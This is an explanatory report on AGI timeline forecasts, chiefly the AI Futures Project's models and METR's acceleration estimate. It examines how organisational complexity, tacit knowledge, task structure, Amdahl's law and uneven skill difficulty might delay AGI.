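# Factors that could slow the arrival of AGI, and how timeline models treat them

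## What the forecasts predict and the four proposed sources of delay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers and companies disagree about when anyone will build it. Much of the disagreement concerns how much of human work AI would have to master and how hard the last parts will be. People who expect a later date often point to four obstacles: organisations are complicated, their members have a lot of unwritten knowledge, many tasks are structured in ways that suit AI badly, and some mental skills may be far harder to build than others.

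A timeline forecast expresses such views as a probability distribution over dates, which gives the chance that an event will have happened by each year. In August 2026, for instance, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a research group that maintains a mathematical model of AI progress, gave a 60% chance that AI would take over coding at a leading AI company by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. Forecasters usually report only the median, the date at which the chance reaches 50%. Halstead's median falls before 2030, but he leaves a 20% chance that the event won't have happened by January 2035. An obstacle can therefore push the median back, or leave it almost unchanged and make a wait of decades more likely.

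### The milestones

Forecasters predict dates for different events, so two people who seem to disagree by years may have different events in mind. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI that matches or beats the best human specialists at virtually all cognitive tasks, and also calls it Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Surveys often define AGI differently, so in this report the term has the AI Futures Project's meaning unless another definition is given.

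Other milestones are narrower. An automated coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To pass this test, AI working alone would have to handle the full range of coding tasks, because software needs all its parts, but it need not beat the best engineer at each one. The superhuman coder (SC) is a somewhat stronger milestone from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025. It does all the coding that the best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) extends the AC test from coding to all of AI research. A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

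None of the coding milestones requires AI that could run a payroll department or a hospital ward. They still affect when AGI might arrive, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the remaining abilities sooner. But coding milestones are easy to confuse with AGI. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported that progress towards AGI was somewhat slower than expected, but the revised date was for autonomous coding, which the forecasters had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s.

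### Where the forecasts stand

The forecast dates have since moved earlier. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the AC median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

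The biggest reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR also reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. If that finding holds, it is evidence against all four obstacles, at least for AI research inside one company.

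It is hard to know how much to rely on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The pace also came from scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and organisational friction and unwritten knowledge probably matter least on such tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that real work inside those companies is far messier than the benchmarks, and that AI manages much shorter tasks there. Even some people who welcomed the November update do not go that far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

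Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government limits or deliberate pauses. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The supplementary material implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but some of the group's forecasters assumed there would be none, so the older and newer medians are not exactly comparable. The condition matters because AI companies may choose to slow down. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. If these companies did slow down, AGI could arrive well after the forecast date without the forecast having been wrong.

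The four obstacles mostly stay inside the condition, since they concern what AI is able to do.

### Four proposed sources of delay

**The complexity of organisations.** *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who, after a merger, must determine the service date of a group of employees, the date from which their time with the firm counts. The calculation is trivial, but the employee may have to gather the facts from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first.

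Barres and colleagues use the case to distinguish technical from organisational task difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is once the goal, the information and the authority to act are given. Organisational difficulty is what is added when the worker must find those things, reconcile them or obtain them from other people and systems. The two can vary independently. A complex engineering problem with a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally easy, the service date is technically easy but organisationally hard, and designing a clinical trial for a new drug is hard in both respects. Headcount is a poor guide to organisational difficulty, because many people working independently need little coordination. The difficulty depends on who relies on whom, and for what, which Barres and colleagues sort into six dimensions. They argue that few benchmarks measure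 whether AI can do such work, but do not claim that it cannot.

**Unwritten knowledge spread across many people.** Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and often cannot put into words. A baker knows by touch when the dough needs more water. In a small firm, one person knows which supplier runs late in winter, another knows which customer wants bad news by telephone, and neither has had a reason to write this down. Asking the right person may settle the service-date case, but someone with tacit knowledge may be unable to explain it, so a newcomer, human or AI, has to learn it from examples and practice.

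**The structure of tasks.** A task is messy if its goals are unclear, information is missing, conditions change, or nothing can check success automatically. In a house renovation, for example, the owners change their minds, an early decision about pipes limits a later one about walls, and no automatic check shows whether the plan was any good. Adding up a month's expenses is much less messy, since the total can be checked against the bank statement. AI can now often complete very large software jobs if the result takes little effort to verify, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes. It is unclear how much of the remaining work is as easy to verify.

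**The unequal difficulty of cognitive skills.** A pocket calculator beats every accountant at arithmetic and cannot read a letter from the tax office. Modern AI is far broader, but it may still be lopsided. In late November 2026 thezvi, in *AI #196*, reported a rush of mathematical proofs by AI and, in the same post, called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one commentator's taste, and writing may catch up quickly. It does illustrate why unevenness matters so much for AGI in particular. Suppose AI reaches expert level in skill 1 at date T₁, in skill 2 at date T₂, and so on up to skill n. A milestone that requires all of the skills arrives at

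T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

so rapid progress on the easy skills does nothing for the date once a single hard one is holding it up. "Virtually all" tasks is a slightly gentler standard than all of them, but the date still depends on the slow end of the list. For AC the list contains only the skills that coding needs. A stubborn skill outside coding could therefore leave the AC date untouched and delay AGI by years.

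The four sources of delay overlap in practice. For example, a former employee's memory of what managers promised before a merger can involve both an organisational problem and tacit knowledge. But the sources call for different remedies. Access and permission might solve an organisational problem, while a lack of tacit knowledge might require long exposure to a workplace.

### Delay in capability and delay in adoption

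Suppose a firm's AI fails to produce the service dates. If it had every document and permission to write to the administrator, but relied on a clause that a later agreement had replaced, then it cannot yet do the job, and the delay comes from limited capability. If the legal department never let it open the personnel files, the firm has not learned whether the AI could do the job. If it could, the delay comes from slow adoption. A fair trial would give the AI the same access and introductions that a competent new employee would get.

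AGI is a capability milestone, so slow adoption does not by itself delay it. Discussions of timelines often conflate capability with adoption, as Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, did in remarks that HotNews.ro reported. He said that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with many more practical skills for the complexity of the real world, which is a claim about capability. He also said that enormous inertia will delay complete social change, which is mainly a claim about adoption. Both claims may be true, but only the first is a direct reason to expect AGI later.

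AI's effects on the economy have so far been more modest and uneven than the pace of model development would suggest. Barres and colleagues offer organisational difficulty as one of several possible explanations. Productivity figures would look much the same whether firms cannot get useful work out of AI or have not seriously tried.

Slow adoption can, however, also slow progress in capabilities. If AI has to learn workplace knowledge from examples of practice, developers need records of real work, and firms that keep AI out don't supply them. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. In the August update, Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where artificially generated data is a poor substitute. Disappointing sales would also eventually slow the growth of the computing power used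 to train later systems, because developers pay for chips with revenue and with investment that expected revenue attracts.

For coding, both links look weaker. AI companies use their own products and can record their own engineers at work, so they don't have to wait for cautious firms such as insurers. Abilities that AI companies don't use every day are more vulnerable to delay, and AGI includes many of these.

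### How a forecasting model can include a factor

The models rely mainly on time horizon, effective compute and coding uplift. Time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better methods reach the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles for the same amount of computing power. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. At an uplift of 2, a team finishes in one month work that would take two months without AI.

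None of these has "organisations" or "tacit knowledge" in its name, but the models may still account for both, because a factor can affect a forecast without being named.

The most visible way for a model to account for a source of delay is through an explicit input. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how difficulty is distributed among coding tasks. One setting gives a long tail, in which AI can do most tasks fairly early but masters the last few only at a much higher level of capability. With another setting, automation happens nearly all at once. The parameter covers part of what people mean by task structure and uneven skills, but only within coding.

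A forecast can also account for a factor indirectly, through another input. Halstead considers it plausible that "epistemics and alignment", roughly an AI's reliability in judging what is true and in doing what people intend, will be the bottleneck for AC. But these weaknesses have already been limiting uplift, so a forecast that extrapolates uplift should reflect them. The same goes for meetings, approvals and unwritten knowledge inside an AI company, insofar as they limit how much AI speeds up its engineers. Halstead also notes that the past trend will prove too optimistic if the weak ability improves more slowly than the others and gains in the others cannot make up for it, because the weak ability will then restrict output more and more.

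Finally, the forecaster can run the model and then adjust the result by judgement. Lifland moves his AC dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations. He has some reason to do this, because the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for SC, while his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right. Halstead's 60% and 80% are also adjusted by judgement, down from 70% and nearly 90% in the model. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of requiring at least six months between AC and AGI, because the model may omit steps that have to happen in sequence.

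A judgement of this kind is the easiest way to account for an obstacle that nobody knows how to measure, but it is also the hardest to check. It can also lead a forecaster to count the same obstacle twice. For example, uplift extrapolated from a company with many meetings and approvals already reflects the friction they cause, so a forecaster who then adds two years for that friction needs a reason to think it will get worse.

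## Why organisations and their unwritten knowledge might slow AGI

A forecaster who adds years to an AGI timeline because of organisational friction has to explain why that friction would be harder for AI than the tasks it already does well. The usual explanation comes from organisation theory, the study of how firms and other institutions divide and coordinate work. Most of that theory is decades older than today's AI.

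People do most economically valuable work inside organisations. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms hire people and direct them because arranging every piece of work through the market is costly. What one employee can finish then depends on what others do, know and decide. In an example from Barres and colleagues, a production engineer needs information from the design department, approval from finance to buy parts, and a manager's decision to go ahead.

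Nobody in an organisation has all the knowledge it runs on. Friedrich Hayek made the same point about economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), arguing that central planners would fail because the facts they needed were scattered among people who each knew only their own circumstances. Some of an organisation's knowledge is also tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. For example, they recognise a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how.

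Hierarchy is one way organisations manage without anyone having to learn everything. In the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who may pass the rarest ones further up. People still have to recognise which problems to pass on.

So an AI could match every worker on isolated tasks, where the difficulty is purely technical, and still not match the organisation. But this is only a possibility, and Garicano's model also gives a reason to doubt it. Firms divide knowledge among specialists because each specialism takes a person years to learn. An AI that already knows law, accounting and engineering has fewer problems to pass on, and might not need some of the structure that makes organisations hard to work in.

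### Six conditions of organisational work

Barres and colleagues sort the sources of organisational difficulty into six conditions: interdependence, information, authority, timing, incentives and change. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluation and training data and would benefit if AI developers decided they needed tests of organisational work. The conditions themselves come from long-established research on human firms.

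Tasks depend on one another to different degrees. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three forms of interdependence. Work is pooled when people work separately and their results are combined, as when two branches of a shop add up their sales. It is sequential when one task must be finished before the next can start. A nurse, for example, cannot give a routine dose until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. Work is reciprocal when each task affects the other, as when a lawyer drafts a contract while negotiating it. An AI agent with a self-contained task only has to finish it. In sequential work it must also handle the hand-offs, and in reciprocal work it must keep adjusting to people who are adjusting to it.

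A self-contained task also comes with the information needed to do it, or at least somewhere to look it up. Inside a firm, the agent has to work out what it doesn't know, find out who does, and decide which of two contradictory sources to believe. Better search alone won't solve this, because the agent has to get the information from a colleague or from a system that somebody else controls. If the colleague can't put the knowledge into words, the agent has to infer it from how the colleague works.

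Authority is easy to overlook in a test because whoever sets the task also allows the agent to act. Barres and colleagues use a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions, which often goes to whoever knows most. A manager, for example, may sign whatever the senior engineer recommends. An agent has to learn whose signature it needs and whose opinion decides the outcome, and to stop when someone else has to decide. If it skips a required approval, it can fail even when its recommendation is correct.

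Timing can be difficult even in a short task. The agent may have to send the slowest request first, do other work while it waits for a reply, and deliver the result before the people who need it have moved on.

Incentives matter because the people an agent depends on may have goals that conflict with its task. Staff who fear for their department's budget may delay an answer or give a slanted one. The agent then has to notice the problem, negotiate, or find another source. In a self-contained task, usually nobody has a reason to withhold or distort information.

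Conditions may also change during the work, such as when a customer revises the order or another department cancels the product. In many benchmarks, only the agent's own actions change anything, so the agent never has to check whether its original plan still makes sense.

The six conditions do not add up to a single score, as Barres and colleagues warn, so a forecaster cannot convert them directly into years of delay. They can also make each other worse. Unclear authority, for example, goes from a nuisance to a serious problem when a deadline is a day away. Barres and colleagues think faster AI may add to the difficulty, because people and agents who produce drafts in minutes have to adjust to one another more often. Fewer than a quarter of the prominent benchmarks they reviewed claim to cover any of the six conditions, so how well AI copes with them is mostly unknown.

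### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Difficult work isn't necessarily slow to automate, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give a reason it might be in "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post they reviewed in draft, sets out the reasoning. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. Each stage depends on lessons from later ones. If developers can learn those lessons only from real use, they can't improve AI much faster than people deploy it.

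Unwritten knowledge is one reason AGI might arrive more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". Companies also guard trade secrets, and privacy, security and regulation restrict what developers can collect. The essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads. Testing outside real conditions can be misleading. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

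Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued against a forecast of AGI by 2027 because nobody has recorded most expertise in a usable form. He quoted the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang and the journalist Arjun Ramani, who noted that experts often have a good answer they never bothered to record, while a master chef may be unable to explain a skill. These problems differ because an interviewer could recover the expert's answer, but only practice is likely to convey the chef's skill.

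Other parts of Kannegieter's case are now out of date. He cited the ARC benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024, against a human average of 84%. By 2026 the best scores were around 98%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. This improvement is a reason to be wary of his general pessimism, but it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because an ARC puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it.

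Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say concerns AI's impact rather than its abilities. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A hospital's approval procedure is one such limit and delays only adoption, but the need to learn from use could delay AGI as well.

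It can be hard to tell which kind of delay is occurring. In a set of slides, Narayanan gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Yet the profession is projected to grow for decades, and apparently not because anyone has identified a capability at which radiologists are still better. Narayanan suggests that "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks". The employment figures fit two explanations. Radiologists may do something valuable that nobody has named, in which case AI can't yet do the job, or hospitals, insurers and patients may want a human to be responsible.

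A slow start is also weak evidence of later speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore follow the path of earlier technologies.

### How AI could acquire the knowledge

AI can read written records in minutes when a new employee would need weeks, and some models can now take in millions of tokens (fragments of text) at a time. With access to a firm's records, AI should solve a good part of Hayek's problem inside the firm, since much of the scattered knowledge is in files that no single person has time to read.

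Access to files may not be enough, though. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how coding agents struggle at large companies. AI models have trained on the documented conventions of public software projects, but a company's own conventions, and the reasons behind its old decisions, may exist only in engineers' heads. The agent guesses and breaks a rule, an engineer corrects it, and the agent breaks another. The failed attempts accumulate in the text the agent is working from and make it perform worse. Bakal concludes that the bottleneck is knowledge, not model capability. That is a strong claim from someone proposing a way to organise knowledge, and one could equally argue that a more capable agent would ask before guessing.

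Firms can also write down more of what they know. At Yahoo, where Bakal works, engineers can use 87 "skills", packages of instructions that tell agents how to carry out company procedures and which constraints to respect. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, or about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. This figure measures how much the skills help people who still do the job. Simpler instruction files have a mixed record. Bakal cites Liu and colleagues, who found that these files cut agents' running time by 28%, and Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Writing more down evidently helps only if someone selects and structures it well.

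Recording can't capture knowledge that nobody can express. Gabriel Szulanski, whose research on transfers within firms Bakal draws on, found three main causes of "sticky" knowledge, which is hard to transfer. People may not know why a practice works, the recipient may lack the background to absorb it, or the relationship between source and recipient may be difficult. AI has plenty of background and doesn't get tired of asking, but it has no special advantage when the expert doesn't know why the practice works. Brown and Duguid point out in *Knowledge and Organization* that other researchers describe firms' knowledge as "leaky" instead. They explain the contrast by looking at communities of practice, groups of people who share a line of work. If knowledge travels easily within such groups, an agent might learn more by taking part in a team's work than by reading its documents.

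The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses Narayanan and Kapoor's example of driving to consider how long AI would take to learn on the job. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The paper argues that self-driving cars took decades because AI learned much less from each hour of experience, and that this data efficiency can improve. The comparison somewhat understates the experience human drivers need, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. Still, it makes decades of delay look less inevitable. New engineers usually get used to a company's code over weeks and months, so an AI that learned as efficiently as they do would need about that long in each workplace. The argument doesn't establish when AI will become that efficient.

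Narayanan and Kapoor see further limits where learning requires experiments on people or organisations, which societies rightly restrict. The AI Futures Project replies that social knowledge is a skill like any other and that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from. But those conversations rarely include what happened after the user took the advice.

AI can also be copied, unlike a human apprentice. Second Thoughts cites the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who imagines Google making a million copies of AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their judgement and tacit knowledge intact. A human master can train a handful of apprentices, whereas one AI that learned a craft over several years could pass it to every copy at once. The time and effort of learning would then matter much less for skills that are useful in many places. Copying helps less with facts about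 one firm's suppliers and customers, which are useless elsewhere or confidential.

Copying also requires the AI to keep what it has learned. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, point out that language models have no lasting memory. An agent may work out why a piece of code looks odd, then lose the explanation when its context resets. They propose storing this institutional memory in the code repository, so that later agents find it where they work. So for now, agents depend on some form of record even for what they learned themselves.

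### Organisations built around AI

An AI does not have to join an old organisation and learn its habits. Second Thoughts mentions that nimble start-ups, or firms in lightly regulated countries, might adopt AI first and outcompete the rest. If agents did most of a company's work from the beginning, the company could log their messages and decisions, and it would have few long-serving employees whose unwritten knowledge it needed to recover.

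Barres and colleagues doubt that such a company would escape the six conditions, because a group of agents with different information, roles and goals is itself an organisation, and someone in it still has to decide who may overrule whom. But they admit that their theory is about humans, and that agents may not share the limited attention, specialisation and self-interest that shaped human firms.

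There is an old argument that complex work needs structure, whoever does it. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers who each assemble watches from 1,000 parts. Suppose each added part brings a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. A watchmaker who assembles the watch in one go finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. One who builds stable groups of ten finishes each group with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and by Simon's reckoning works roughly 4,000 times faster. An AI agent on a long job, with limited context and occasional errors, faces a similar problem.

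Waites built a small artificial organisation to write documents. One agent drafts, another checks the facts against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Software enforces the separation, so an agent can't look at material it isn't meant to see, as a human reviewer might. The system completed 69% of 474 small projects, and the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. If it judged them correctly, the structure caught many errors, but Waites ran no controlled comparison and people directed the system throughout. The experiment is about making unreliable agents more reliable and provides little evidence about whether agents could run a firm.

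Wang and colleagues would design such a group differently. They argue that human software teams divide code and roles partly because a person can keep only about seven things in mind. If AI agents copy that division, with one as product manager and another as tester, each has to compress what it knows into a short message for the next. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure this loss of information against the benefit of having a separate agent check the work.

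New organisations could make AI economically important while it was still poor at working in old ones. That wouldn't quite be enough for AGI, because the definition covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", including many that arise in existing human organisations, such as sorting out employees' records after a merger.

### The knowledge inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project's strongest reply is that AI may not need most of the world's unwritten knowledge to automate AI research. AI companies face little regulation and can use their latest models immediately, so Narayanan and Kapoor's cycle of deployment would barely apply.

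Even so, some of the problem remains. Kannegieter thinks unrecorded expertise is especially troublesome for forecasts that rely on AI doing AI research. Researchers find it hard to explain how they choose a promising experiment or sense that a result is too good to be true. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would need this expertise, though an automated coder (AC) could do without much of it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether ability in research carries over to other work. Second Thoughts describes the optimistic case, in which a superhuman coder has general planning and self-management skills that let it learn other jobs with little feedback. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to improve its own data efficiency as it contributes more to AI development. If both happen, unwritten knowledge in hospitals and law firms would delay AGI only briefly after research is automated. If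 skills are instead specific to the domains that AI companies train on, AI could need a long apprenticeship in each profession.

### What would have to be true for AGI to arrive later

Unwritten knowledge delays AGI, rather than its adoption, only if AGI requires that knowledge, it is missing from the records available to AI, and AI cannot learn it quickly on the job.

AGI would not need to start with much of the knowledge inside firms. The definition used here requires AGI to match a top expert, and an expert who joins a company doesn't yet know which supplier runs late in winter. AGI would have to be able to find out such things about as well as the expert would. The scattered facts that Hayek had in mind therefore matter less for AGI than the ability to collect them, which includes dealing with reluctant colleagues, unclear authority and the rest of the six conditions. AGI would also need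 the tacit craft that experts take with them from job to job.

People get quick feedback on much of that craft. A negotiator learns within days whether an offer worked, and agents could practise in many places and share what they learned. Progress might be slower on skills such as judging which mergers will succeed. Executives handle only a few mergers in a career, companies keep the details confidential, the outcome takes years to emerge, and nobody would let an AI practise on a hundred firms. Running a million copies of the AI would let it read more files, but wouldn't shorten a five-year wait for results. But human experts have had to learn from the same few cases, and AGI only has to be as good as they are.

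## Why the structure and difficulty of tasks might slow AGI

AI developers depend on feedback to train models, and long tasks provide little of it. Developers mainly use reinforcement learning to teach models to act. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The longer the task, the fewer scores the developer gets for the same money.

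### Late and scarce feedback

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of practice. The model gets 60,000 scores if each attempt takes a minute, but only 100 if each takes ten hours. With a 1% success rate, it would succeed about once in those 100 attempts. Even then, one score at the end of several thousand steps gives little indication of which steps helped.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel used this difficulty to argue against two Anthropic researchers who expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. An agent that prepares a tax return may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether the return is right. It also has to process images of the screen, which takes more compute than processing text, and developers have no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do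 a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week.

Developers can often get feedback before a long task is finished, though. A programmer can run tests after every change to see whether the software still works, and a half-finished tax return can be checked against bank statements. Long tasks also require many of the same skills, such as planning, keeping notes and noticing mistakes, and a model that learns these on tasks of a few hours may be able to use them on tasks of a few months. In a comment collected in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo shares his intuition that going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks is harder than going from one-year tasks to ten-year tasks. If he is right, developers don't need to train AI on year-long tasks for it to be able to do them.

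Results in software support him. On *MirrorCode*, from the research institute Epoch AI, a model took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a program that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But the program's output was easy to check, and how easy a task is to check seems to matter more than how long it is. Steve Newman made this point in late 2024 in *AI is Racing Forward*, on his blog Second Thoughts. Tasks with clear right answers and little outside context are the easiest to test and train AI on, so tests make AI look closer to general ability than it is. He compared AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, swimming and gymnastics but has never entered an event with an opponent or a teammate.

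Newman's examples of tasks that AI could not yet do included fixing an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel. One reader objected that AI might need only the team's email and chat history to do the first. The novel is a better example. Newman guessed that later models would perform astonishing feats and still fail to write one, and thezvi's complaint about AI's prose two years later fits that guess.

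Scarce feedback is therefore a good reason to expect slow progress on work where success becomes clear only late, costs a lot to measure or is a matter of taste. It gives little reason to expect slow progress on long tasks in general or on most coding.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

A long task may also be less demanding than it looks. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on massive software tasks, estimated that AI could now do some jobs that would take a person months or years. One commenter suggested measuring such jobs by the fewest hours each person would need to work on the task if the supply of people were unlimited.

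T might be an hour for counting the stock in a warehouse, since each person can count one shelf. T is about a month for a mathematical proof that depends on a month of thinking about one structure, and hiring more people doesn't help. Rebuilding an existing program is more like counting stock, because a newcomer can choose one failing test, look up how the original program behaves, fix that one fault and leave. The commenter thought T might be only a few days or a week for the jobs in Greenblatt's post. A crowd working this way would make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly how the commenter saw AI's work on such projects.

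If this is right, AI's success on months-long projects that split easily says little about how it would do on projects that don't.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but thought unlimited labour was too generous a standard. AI usually does these jobs for less than a person would cost, so he would cap the crowd's total hours at about 100 times what the task normally takes. He also pointed out that AI is already extremely good, compared with people, at understanding a complicated situation from clear written notes, and may soon be especially good at leaving notes for its successors. AI agents working in succession would then lose much less at each handover than temporary workers would. He thought such AI might speed up AI research a lot even if T were only about a week.

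Nobody knows how much of the world's work splits in this way. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog weakly guesses that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that if any task could be split without loss, AI that could do every one-second task could run the economy. He finds this absurd, because the pieces depend on so much context and because it would be very hard to work out which piece had caused a failure. Somebody also has to split each job into pieces, and an AI that can do every piece may not be able to do that.

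The reply about notes fails where the worker builds up tacit knowledge during the task. For example, an engineer who has spent six months on a system has a feel for which changes are dangerous. So the argument holds for tasks that depend on this kind of knowledge.

### Amdahl's law

Even if AI could do most of a job, the rest would limit how fast the whole job went. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

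S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI makes 90% of the work 20 times faster. Nine months of work shrink to 0.45 months, but the tenth month is unchanged, so the project takes 1.45 months and is 6.9 times faster overall. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the project would still take a month, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 10 times.

Newman called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law. In that scenario, a superhuman coder makes AI research five times faster. Amdahl's law rules this out if more than 20% of research continues at its old pace, even if coding takes no time. Making research 100 times faster would require less than 1% of it to stay at the old pace.

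Newman also drew on the forecasters' own estimates of how long each step would take between AI that got top marks on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and an SC. The median estimates added up to between 30 and 75 months at the ordinary pace of progress. One of the forecasters replied that the total was not a calendar forecast, since it left out both the speed-up from AI and an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff after 2028. Newman hadn't meant it as one. The exchange ended with a small correction, that the estimates assumed computing power would keep growing as it had recently, and left his main objection unanswered.

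Kokotajlo answers more directly in a comment under Patel's essay. He expects a superhuman coder to speed up the search for better algorithms, leading to AI that can do the rest of research and speed up progress again. On this view, the remaining 10% would go unautomated only temporarily.

This answer is plausible but slightly incomplete. Until AI masters the remaining parts of research, those parts also slow the work of getting AI to master them. Greater skill also can't remove every delay, since any researcher has to wait for a large training run to finish. In his 2025 case for long timelines, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected shortages of computing power for experiments and of real-world data to stop a runaway acceleration. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than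 doubled.

However, Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If coding took almost no time, researchers could replace some large experiments with thousands of small ones, or write far more efficient software for the large ones, which would change what makes up the slow 10%. How far such substitution can go is an empirical question, which the production models described later treat in more detail.

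The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show whether tasks that AI can't accelerate will limit later progress. Even if AI caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration, Amdahl's law would allow up to 53% of the work (1/1.9) to have stayed at its old pace. If AI couldn't speed up the last tenth of the work, that would have had little effect on the overall pace so far.

Amdahl's law is a strong objection to forecasts that research will go dozens of times faster soon after AI takes over coding. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts of AGI within several years, because even a 6.9-fold speedup would fit ten years of research into about 17 months.

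### Easy for people, hard for machines

The part of a job that is slowest to automate may not be the part that people find difficult. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are. On this account, people are bad at arithmetic because it is a recent skill.

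Erdil applied the paradox to the cost of automation. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks like online research. If this advantage keeps shrinking, AI will do the last human tasks no more cheaply than people do, and automating all remote work will initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it.

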